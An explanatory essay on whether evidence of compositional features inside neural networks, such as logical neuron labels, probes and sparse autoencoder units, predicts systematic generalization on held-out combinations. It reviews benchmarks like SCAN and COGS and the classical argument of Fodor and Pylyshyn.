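# Does evidence of compositional features inside neural networks predict systematic generalization?

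## Familiar parts, new combinations: the background

Systematic generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to name the colour and shape of objects, using pictures of red squares, red circles and blue squares, and then shows it a blue circle. The blue circle is a *held-out combination*, meaning that it was absent from training but all its parts occurred there. If the network outputs "blue, circle", it has generalized systematically in this one case. If it outputs "blue, square", it has probably given the label of the most similar training picture.

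We can't tell from a perfect training score which answer the network will give. It could get the training pictures right by storing three separate answers, or by working out colour and shape independently and reporting both. Both methods give the same answers on every training picture but different answers on the blue circle. They also differ inside the network, so we might be able to predict the answer by looking there to find out which method the network uses. Researchers who study the insides of networks have many findings that look useful for this, such as a single number that seems to stand for "water and not blue", but it is much less clear whether such findings support the prediction.

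### What there is to find inside a network

The smallest part of a network is the *unit*, a number that varies with the input. Its value for a given input is its *activation*. A unit is usually a neuron, which adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, and applies a threshold or other nonlinear function to the sum. The term also covers the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first one's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

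The activations of a layer with 500 units form a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a weighted mixture of units. Directions matter because the network may encode "blue" as a shift along a direction to which hundreds of units each contribute a little, rather than in a single unit for colour. A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit or direction tracks.

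To find features, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. For example, they run many pictures through the network, record the activations, and train the probe to tell red from blue. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which probes recovered properties that had no bearing on the network's task.

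The stronger tool is a *causal intervention*, in which the researcher edits the internal representation and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) describes a simple example. In a network that predicts the next word, Lakretz and colleagues found a very small number of units that encoded whether a distant subject was singular or plural. When they fixed those units at zero, the network's accuracy in choosing between "understand" and "understands" fell towards chance. For the coloured shapes, the equivalent would be to shift the activations for a red circle along the colour direction and check whether only the colour in the answer changes, giving "blue, circle".

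### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The principle of compositionality comes from the study of language. It is the idea that the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) trace its history in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. Philosophers credit the principle to Gottlob Frege, though he never stated it explicitly. Rudolf Carnap stated it and used it to design artificial languages for logic and science. It became a hypothesis about what happens in speakers' minds only after Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s.

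Applied to networks, the idea becomes that of a *compositional code*, a scheme in which one rule computes the representation of a whole from the representations of its parts and their arrangement. If *r* stands for "the representation of", then

*r*(whole) = *f*(*r*(part 1), *r*(part 2), …, arrangement),

with the same *f* for every whole. Most of the weight rests on "the same *f*". A table with a separate entry for each pair of colour and shape also leads from parts to wholes, but it gives nothing for a pair that has no entry.

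A system's abilities show *systematicity* if being able to handle some combinations of parts brings the ability to handle their rearrangements. The standard example is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the concept famous in 1988, when they argued that human thought is systematic and that neural networks do not explain why it should be.

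*Productivity* is the ability to handle structures longer or deeper than any encountered before. Researchers often conflate it with systematicity, but either can occur without the other. The opening example doesn't involve productivity, because a blue circle is neither longer nor deeper than a red one. Baroni points out that productivity, in turn, does not require systematic rules. The linguist Charles Hockett, for instance, imagined an early stage of language in which speakers coined new expressions by blending unanalysed wholes, in no consistent way. A network that fails on a long command may therefore have trouble with the command's length rather than with combining its parts.

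Russin and colleagues recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about how to tell a compositional speaker from one who has memorized everything. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which gives a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. They behave identically on all hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching each of them a sentence with a new name, *Fz*, and then testing them on *Gz* and *Hz*. Nearly all modern tests of systematic generalization follow this plan, and they differ mainly in how far the test items are from the training items.

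### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Hadley sorted such tests by difficulty, according to the grammatical positions in which a learner has already encountered each word.

| Level | What is new at test | A training sentence | A test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systematicity | The combination of words. Each word has already filled the same position in some other sentence. | Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. |
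| Quasi-systematicity | The combination, now inside an embedded clause. Simple sentences have already shown each word in that position. | Mary loves John. | Jim knows that Mary loves John. |
| Strong systematicity | A word's position. The word never filled it in training, in a simple or an embedded clause. | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |

Each training sentence shown stands for a larger set. In the first row, the learner has also seen "Jim loves John", so "John" is familiar as an object. In the second, it has seen other sentences that begin "Jim knows that". In the third, "hedgehog" has appeared only as a subject.

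Vegner and colleagues use the levels to grade modern tests and find that many are easier than claimed. Tests in which a network must recognize new mixtures of colour, shape and size, including the blue circle, reach only the weak level, because colour always has the same role. They add that the levels fit images only loosely, since there is no settled grammar of images. They also conjecture that weak systematicity should yield no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length puts at least one word in an unseen position. Quasi-systematicity should yield some productivity, and strong systematicity should yield full productivity.

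### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, one of two tests that shaped the modern debate, is a miniature language of navigation commands. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The network takes a command as input and outputs the actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of the recurrent networks then in use, which read a sentence one word at a time, and varied which commands they left out of training.

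When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the held-out commands right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. The third design was closest to Evans's. One command appeared in training only on its own, while every other command appeared in all its combinations, and they tested the networks on the missing combinations. The best score was 90.3% when the isolated command was "turn left" and 1.2% when it was "jump".

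The gap between the last two numbers matches a difference in the training data. LTURN appears throughout the data even when the phrase "turn left" does not, because "walk left" also begins with a left turn, so the network had plenty of evidence about how LTURN combines with other actions. It had no such evidence about JUMP, which appeared only as the answer to "jump". Adding 8 composed "jump" commands to the training set raised the score to 38.3%, adding 16 raised it to 77.8%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner with the rule "*x* twice means do *x* and do *x* again" should not need 32 examples to apply it to "jump".

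The "jump" test may have been unfair, because a learner that meets a word only in isolation might reasonably conclude that the word does not combine. Loula and colleagues therefore held out only the pairing of "around" with "right", after showing each word in many other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization this way, but still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. Conversely, Vegner and colleagues report an argument by Bastings and colleagues that simple modelling tricks can produce good SCAN scores without any structured representation.

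*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English by having networks translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. The training set of 24,155 examples had deliberate gaps, which were covered by 21 kinds of test case with a thousand sentences each. The hedgehog pair in the table illustrates one kind. In another, networks train on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the modified noun is always an object, and are tested on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where it is the subject.

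All three architectures scored 96 to 99% on ordinary test sentences, but averaged only 16 to 35% on combinations left out of training. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start could change its score by several percentage points. The models did better when a familiar word appeared in a familiar structure, but one they had not seen it in before. They scored at or near zero on new structures, such as a modified subject or deeper nesting. Training on a hundred examples of each word instead of one considerably improved scores on the familiar structures. A Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

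Part of that failure was due to the test. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified incidental details of the formulas, such as variable numbering, that strongly affected the scores. When those details were changed but the meanings were kept, the same kinds of model did much better on new structures. A low COGS score from 2020 is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot compose meanings.

### Held-out combinations in 2026

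The early scores came from small networks trained from scratch, and higher scores are now possible. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that specialized methods reach near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, though they need extra training data or architectures that are unproven beyond such tests.

General-purpose language models without those aids fall in between. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Depending on the model and the training method, the models scored 81 to 84% on COGS, 69 to 79% on SCAN's "turn left" test and 12 to 23% on its length test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer, beat training by imitation throughout. The errors of the models trained by imitation tended to reproduce structures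 that were common in training. Despite having billions of parameters, the models trailed the best recurrent network of 2017 on "turn left". The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but general competence in English is evidently not enough to produce systematic generalization.

Another route is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small artificial languages so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In 2023 Lake and Baroni presented such a model as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the model on 100 new, randomly generated phrases in the same artificial languages. It interpreted 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. It had trained on rules with outputs two to eight symbols long, and it could not learn a rule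 that repeats its input nine times. These results count against the claim that the model is systematic. Nobody has given the new phrases to human subjects, so the results don't show how the model compares with people.

In the largest study of cases like the blue circle, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models with some combinations of attributes held out. They controlled how much a test picture could differ from its closest training picture. If the pictures vary in size, shape and colour, every picture in a mild test shares at least two of these attributes with some training picture, while a severe test guarantees only at least one. Accuracy mostly rose with the overlap, even though the amount and variety of training data stayed fixed. On two of the six datasets, most models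 were close to perfect on the milder tests but struggled on the severe one. ResNet-18, a standard image network, named every attribute correctly in 24.7% of the held-out pictures from one dataset and 11.3% from another. A report that a network "generalizes to new combinations" therefore means little unless we know how much those combinations differ from the ones in training.

In all these tests, each part works the same way whatever it is combined with, so "twice" does the same thing to "jump" as to "walk". *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) tests parts that interfere with one another. Its networks receive two six-by-six grids of digits and must find a sequence of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns the first into the second. Moves overlap, so a later one can undo or hide part of an earlier one. The largest network solved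 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles, 55.3% of a set built to contain many such interactions, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set. Length does not explain the drop, because the network solved 54.3% of the middle third, where puzzles took five to eight moves, within the training range of one to nine. When the researchers limited the interactions, the score returned to roughly the ordinary level. The networks were small, with at most 88 million parameters, and trained only on these puzzles, but the result suggests that much of the recent success on held-out combinations depends on parts that do not interfere with one another.

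In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that language models remain unreliable at solving new problems by composing familiar ones, even as they perform superhuman feats. Their remedy is a harness, a program around the model that decides what text each call to the model receives. In the version that worked best, the model writes code that cuts a long document into pieces and hands each piece to a fresh copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on short tasks only, and its performance carried over to versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the bare model improved less. Most of this is productivity, though some of the skill also transferred between subject areas. The division of labour matters for anyone who wants to infer structure inside a network from good behaviour, because each call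 contains something familiar and the program does much of the composing.

Neural networks have improved very quickly at unfamiliar tasks. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard set-up. These results show that neural networks can solve at least some tasks outside their training examples.

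These scores are weaker evidence about systematic generalization in the strict sense. Showing that an item is a held-out combination requires knowing that the training data contained its parts but not their combination, and outsiders do not know what a frontier model was trained on. Vegner and colleagues make this point about large pretrained models in general. They also judge that the original ARC puzzles, from 2019, may well demand strong systematicity but cannot be graded objectively, because there is no systematic description of how they were constructed. A high SCAN score from a frontier model would have the same weakness, and because SCAN has been public for years, the model may also have trained on it.

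### Two questions about the inside

Behavioural tests thus support firm conclusions about small networks with known training data but much less firm ones about the systems that matter most, which is a good reason to look for evidence inside the networks. For any such evidence, we need to ask whether it shows that the network has a compositional code and whether it predicts behaviour on held-out combinations.

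Compositional features and systematic behaviour can occur separately. A network might represent colour and shape cleanly in its early layers but not use those representations in later ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, which a system could handle perfectly by storing all four as a list, without representing *a*, *b* or *R* at all.

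The first SCAN experiments included a small case of the second question. Lake and Baroni compared the internal states that one of their networks produced for different commands, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The state for "run", which had appeared in every kind of combination, was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The state for "jump", which had appeared only alone, was most similar to "run", at just 0.15. In a network also trained on "jump" in combinations, the state for "jump" was close to those for other verbs, much as the state for "run" was. The network in which "jump" was isolated failed on "jump twice", and someone who had checked the similarities first could have guessed that result. The similarities don't settle the first question, since a verb's state can be close to those of other verbs in a network that has no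 general rule for "twice".

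## Units labelled with AND, OR and NOT

Similarities between internal states show at most that a network treats two words alike. A *logical label* seems to show more. It is a formula over human concepts, built with AND, OR and NOT, that a researcher assigns to a unit because it describes the inputs that activate the unit. If a unit in an image classifier has the label "water and not blue", how the researcher chose that label determines whether we can conclude that the network has concepts of water and of blue, that it combines them, or that it could combine other concepts in the same way.

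### How a unit gets its formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the method that later work builds on. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognizes scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. A convolutional unit has a separate activation for each region of a picture, so its activations form a rough map of where it responds. The method also needs pictures in which annotators have marked which concepts apply to each pixel. Mu and Andreas used a collection with 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

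They began by turning each unit's map into a yes-or-no mask. For every unit they found the activation that it exceeds on only 0.5% of all pixels, and they counted the unit as active above that threshold. They then compared the mask with the annotators' masks, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the unit is active and the label is true) / (pixels where the unit is active, the label is true, or both).

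A score of 1 means the two masks coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. For example, suppose a picture has only eight patches and the unit is active in the first four.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | | |
| Water | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
| River | | | | yes | | | | |
| Blue | | | | | yes | yes | | yes |

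The unit and the label "water" share three patches, and together they cover seven, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. "Water and not blue" excludes patches 5 and 6, so three of five patches are shared and the score is 0.60. "(Water or river) and not blue" adds patch 4, which raises the score to 4/5, or 0.80. One unit in the real network has this last label.

With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of just three concepts, too many to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They scored all the single concepts, kept the ten best, extended each by one concept in every possible way, kept the ten best results, and continued up to a maximum length. They left out relations such as "above" and "below", so no formula can distinguish a dog above a car from a car above a dog.

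### What the formulas looked like

The best single concept for each unit had a mean IoU of 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean to 0.099. Both values are low. If the two masks are equally large, they share 11% of their area at an IoU of 0.059 and 18% at 0.099. Still, the longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. One unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to most kinds of sports field.

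Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 40 responded to at least some unrelated things and that 88 had learned something meaningful. In 50 of the 88, the formula listed related concepts, such as various kinds of tower. In another 28, the words in the formula seemed unrelated, but the pictures that activated the unit had something in common. Only 10 units had a formula of the form "A and not B", like the water unit.

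A first reason for caution comes from the group of 28, where one unit had the label "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which the annotators had no label. The unit seems to respond to a single visual property, and its label joins three concepts with OR because the list of concepts didn't include that property.

### Better labels, better or worse accuracy

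Mu and Andreas also tested whether the network is more accurate when units with better-fitting formulas are active. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate that unit. In the image network, this accuracy had a positive correlation of 0.31 with the unit's IoU.

The paper repeats the analysis on a network for natural language inference, which decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the concepts were the presence of particular words or parts of speech in either sentence, along with the share of words that the two sentences have in common. This time the correlation was −0.60, so units with better-fitting formulas tended to be active on inputs where the network was less accurate.

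The lists of concepts explain the reversal. Annotators of scenes mark things that matter for recognizing them, such as beds and water, so a unit that matches their labels is likely to be useful. But whether one sentence follows from another rarely depends on whether a few words are present. If a short formula over words describes a unit well, the unit is probably tracking a shortcut. One unit, whose formula began with "nobody" in the hypothesis (IoU 0.465), pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly found that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, the network answered "contradiction".

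A high IoU therefore means a unit matches a particular list of concepts, which can be good or bad for accuracy. Neither correlation involved held-out combinations, so neither measures systematic generalization.

Mu and Andreas tested prediction more directly with the water unit, which is one of the units that contribute most to the answer "swimming hole". If the unit responds only to water that isn't blue, making the water blue should weaken that answer. When they made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto". The label had therefore predicted a change in behaviour on a picture that the network had never received. But several other image networks made the same mistake, which suggests that they had all learned to associate blue water with grottoes from their shared training data.

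### "Water and not blue", or murky water?

A formula describes when a unit is active, but different mechanisms can make a unit active at the same times. Imagine two networks. In the first, one unit has the value 1 for water and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for blue. A later unit subtracts the second value from the first and is active if the result exceeds 0.5. Water that isn't blue gives 1, blue water gives 0, and blue sky gives −1, so the later unit computes "water and not blue". In the second network, a unit directly detects the brownish-green texture of murky water, and no unit represents blue.

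On ordinary photographs of lakes and ponds, a unit that responds to water that isn't blue and a unit that responds to murky water could be active in the same places and get the same label. Recolouring the water blue wouldn't distinguish them, since both would switch off. A picture of bright red water might, because the first unit would be active and the second probably would not. Even the first unit might not count as compositional in the classical sense, since Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a node labelled "A and B" need not have A and B as parts. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

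The label also depends on which concepts and which range of activations the researcher chooses. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user enter any list of concepts, which a second model then marks in the pictures. If the list included "murky water", the search might well return that phrase instead of a formula, even though the network had not changed. La Rosa and Gilpin also divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula in each. With human annotations, the mean IoU fell from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations, so they leave out most of a unit's behaviour.

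Formulas of up to ten concepts include all the single concepts, so the best formula can't score lower than the best single concept. The rise in score from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore not evidence that the units combine concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that without a limit on length, the best possible score would converge to 1. Mu and Andreas also found that only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, while every ten-concept label did, and they took this as a sign of specialization. But with billions of formulas available for 512 units, we should expect few repeats even if many of the units were much alike.

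The main contribution of the 2026 paper is a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, up to a length of three. La Rosa and Gilpin used it to check the results of beam search on three image networks. Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The better formulas scored only slightly higher. Among the ResNet-18 units whose formula changed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. Yet in each network, the better formula contained different concepts in roughly three quarters or more of the changed cases. Formulas with different meanings can therefore fit a unit almost equally well, and "optimal" means only that a formula has the most overlap with the unit.

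Two formulas with different structures can have the same IoU. Beam search gave one unit the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit detects ball pits except in dining rooms. But the data contain no ball pit in a dining room, so no picture could test that part of the label. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where there are pictures to test it. The two formulas differ only on ball pits in dining rooms. That is a new combination of familiar parts, the kind of case that matters for generalization, and IoU gives no basis for preferring either formula.

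### Checking labels on new inputs

Mu and Andreas's search chooses a formula and scores it on the same pictures, so a fairer test uses new ones. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave each label to an image generator and compared the unit's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on ordinary ones. Their score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They first tried the test on output-layer units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49.

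For units inside the networks, the results depended heavily on the labelling method. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, close to chance, while INVERT scored between 0.73 and 0.96. The comparison did not include Mu and Andreas's formulas. INVERT can also produce formulas, but Kopf and colleagues restricted it to single concepts. Their work shows that published labels can fail badly on new inputs, but it did not test any labels containing AND or NOT.

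Labels for the units of sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They used isolated tokens, which are words or word fragments, as inputs. For each unit in a random sample, they showed another language model 30 tokens that activate the unit and 30 that don't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". That model could also answer that there was no clear pattern.

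The language model offered a rule for 79% of the units, but only 26% of the units had a rule that passed a test on new tokens, so about two thirds of the rules failed. To pass, a rule's accuracy on tokens that activate the unit and its accuracy on tokens that don't had to average at least 75%. Both percentages are for ordinary verbal rules, so all they show about logical labels is that a label's plausibility is poor evidence that it is correct.

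Even a held-out test can overstate how well a rule fits. One rule for a unit associated with the letter *b* scored 0.93 on the held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where an F1 of 1 means that a rule accepts all the right tokens and no others. The held-out samples contained a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' proportions in the vocabulary, which inflates the scores of rules that are too broad.

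### Untrained networks

Another control is to look for interpretable units in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They took 100 units from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each unit. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the unit.

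In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell close to chance. The random networks probably scored well because they still pass on which token they received, so the autoencoder can find units that respond to one token or a handful of them. Such units are easy to explain even though the network has not learned anything, including how to combine concepts.

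In the trained models, but not the random ones, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. The explanation scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier successes with one-layer language models and with networks trained on chess.

They did not test logical formulas. The equivalent control would be to run Mu and Andreas's search on an image network with random weights. If the mean IoU also rose by two thirds as the formulas grew longer, the rise in the trained network would not be evidence about what it had learned.

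### How a sparse autoencoder makes NOT and AND

With sparse autoencoders there is a further complication, because the method that produces the units can itself give them a logical form. From its list of unit activations, an autoencoder must be able to rebuild the layer's original activations, a vector *a*. Its decoder does this by adding up one direction for each unit, multiplied by that unit's activation. In the standard version, training minimizes

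(error in rebuilding *a*) + λ × (sum of the unit activations),

where the number λ sets the price of activity. The second term pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few active units, which tends to make the units easier to label.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the penalty on activations has a side effect when one feature implies another. Suppose that a language model encodes "starts with S" as a direction *s* and the word "short" as a direction *t*, both of length 1 and at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, its activations contain *s* + *t*. An autoencoder with one unit for *s* and one for *t* must activate each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. But if the "short" unit points along *s* + *t*, which has length √2, and the decoder's directions have length 1, a single activation of about 1.41 reconstructs the input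 perfectly. The "starts with S" unit must then stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain *s* twice. Anyone who labels that unit by checking when it is active will therefore label it "starts with S and not 'short'".

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They demonstrated it with artificial data containing four features and an autoencoder with four units. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, one unit was active for "feature 0 and not feature 1", while another was active for feature 1 and added the directions of both features to the reconstruction. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of set-up. None of the four features was a negation, so the autoencoder alone introduced the NOT.

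Absorption also happens in autoencoders for real language models. In one for Gemma-2-2B, one unit was active for most tokens that start with S, but for "short" a different unit was active instead. Chanin and colleagues found that switching off this second unit strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter of "short". If they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the unit, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore still used the feature for "short", but the second unit represented it instead of the one labelled "starts with S". The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released.

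Zhang and colleagues have since shown that absorption does not always involve a specific feature inside a general one. If it did, the absorbing unit's tokens should mostly be a subset of the general unit's, but none of the 7,067 absorbing units they found had as much as 70% of its tokens in that set. In one autoencoder, the unit for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and on 306 of these a unit for the letters "st" was active instead. That unit also responded to "RestController", which does not start with S, so the two units overlap but neither contains the other.

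Many of these autoencoders do not penalize activity and simply keep the *K* strongest units for each token, setting the rest to zero. With *K* = 20, the unit for a letter usually had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but it was set to zero because other units had higher values. A label such as "starts with S and not 'st'" can thus result from the limit on how many units are kept. In Zhang and colleagues' wide autoencoders, absorption affected 22 to 32% of the tokens whose first letter a probe could identify when *K* was 20 to 40, and at most 2.4% when *K* was 160 or more. Whether a unit's label needs an "and not" can therefore depend on *K*, even when the language model is the same.

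Conjunctions can arise in a similar way when a network encodes colour and shape along separate directions and every picture has one colour and one shape. By the same arithmetic as before, separate units for colour and shape incur a penalty of 2 per picture, whereas a unit for each pair, such as "red and square", incurs a penalty of 1.41. With two colours and two shapes, either scheme needs four units, so using pairs lowers the penalty without adding units. Small simulations of this case have produced autoencoders with units for pairs.

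The autoencoder is not making an error here, because if colours and shapes only ever occur in pairs, nothing in the data makes the colour directions more basic than the pair directions. The resulting *conjunction units*, which are active only when two or more given properties occur together, are part of the autoencoder. The network it was trained on may still represent colour and shape separately. How conjunction units in the network itself affect held-out combinations is a separate question. There are signs of composed units in real language models too. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one, which split a unit for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

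### Conjunctions spread over two units

Pairs of units may be better evidence of combination than single units. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and examined the tokens that activated both units. For 37 pairs, a short rule predicted which new tokens would activate both, with an F1 above 0.7. A language model then compared each of these 37 shared sets with the tokens that activated each unit separately. It classified 14 sets as true conjunctions, 16 as capturing only part of what the units had in common, and 7 as coherent but unrelated to anything the units seemed to share.

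One of the 14 came from a unit for ancient peoples and places, such as Mesopotamia and Hadrian, and a unit for words meaning "old" or "outdated". The tokens that activate both include "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". The figure of 14 out of 37 counts overlaps between two units, not single units that represent conjunctions. Almost none of these overlaps matched an existing unit, and the 14 are only 12% of the 120 pairs. The verdicts are also questionable, because the language model was about as likely to classify an overlap as capturing what the two units share when no good rule described it (37%) as when one did (38%).

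"A and not B" did much worse. Zhang and colleagues asked for rules describing the tokens that activate one unit of a pair but not the other, and these rules performed at chance. For most pairs, the tokens were an unrelated mix at the edges of the active unit's range.

They also started from conjunctions that people would recognize and looked for matching units. For combinations such as "starts with *s* and follows a space", a single unit matched in at most 0.3% of cases. No single unit in any of the 36 autoencoders matched "follows a space and starts with a capital letter", but in 36% of the autoencoders the overlap between two units did. A search only for conjunction units would have missed these cases. They look more like composition than a conjunction unit does, because each of the two units is also active in other combinations. However, the evidence consists of overlaps between sets of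 tokens, and testing whether the language model uses the two units together requires a causal intervention.

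## What the classical view requires: constituents that do causal work

Pairs of units look more like composition than single units do because we expect a compositional representation to consist of reusable parts. The most influential account of what these parts must be like is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionism, the attempt to explain the human mind with networks of simple connected units, but researchers still judge artificial networks by the requirements they set.

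### The argument of 1988

The argument starts from the systematicity of mental abilities. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, because they could learn any page without the others. No native speaker has this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals without language are systematic too. They were prepared to bet that no creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They also claimed that anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store."

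Arguing for the classical view from productivity requires the premise that human abilities are unbounded in principle. Opponents of the classical view denied this, pointing out that people fail on sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only short, easy sentences.

Two assumptions would explain why a mind that can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". The first is that the mind represents "John loves the girl" with a structure whose parts stand for John, for loving and for the girl. Such a part is a *constituent* if it also occurs in other complex representations, makes the same contribution there, and affects processing. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to structure, meaning that they depend on how the parts are arranged and work the same way whichever parts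 fill the positions. If both assumptions hold, a mind that can think the first thought already has everything it needs to think the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system with both properties "Classical", and their model for it is the digital computer.

The classical view requires a constituent to make the same contribution to each expression it appears in. Words in idioms don't meet this requirement. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died, and the idiomatic meaning doesn't carry over to "the man kicked over the bucket".

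Nothing prevents a network without constituents from having a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". A theorist could decide to consider only networks that have both, but would then have to explain why every real mind has both. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one mechanism that would ensure this, namely constituents together with processes sensitive to structure. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations, though a network of neurons might implement a classical system.

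Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that critics have often replied that people are less systematic than the classical argument assumes. For example, people's knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid, and the same is true of language models.

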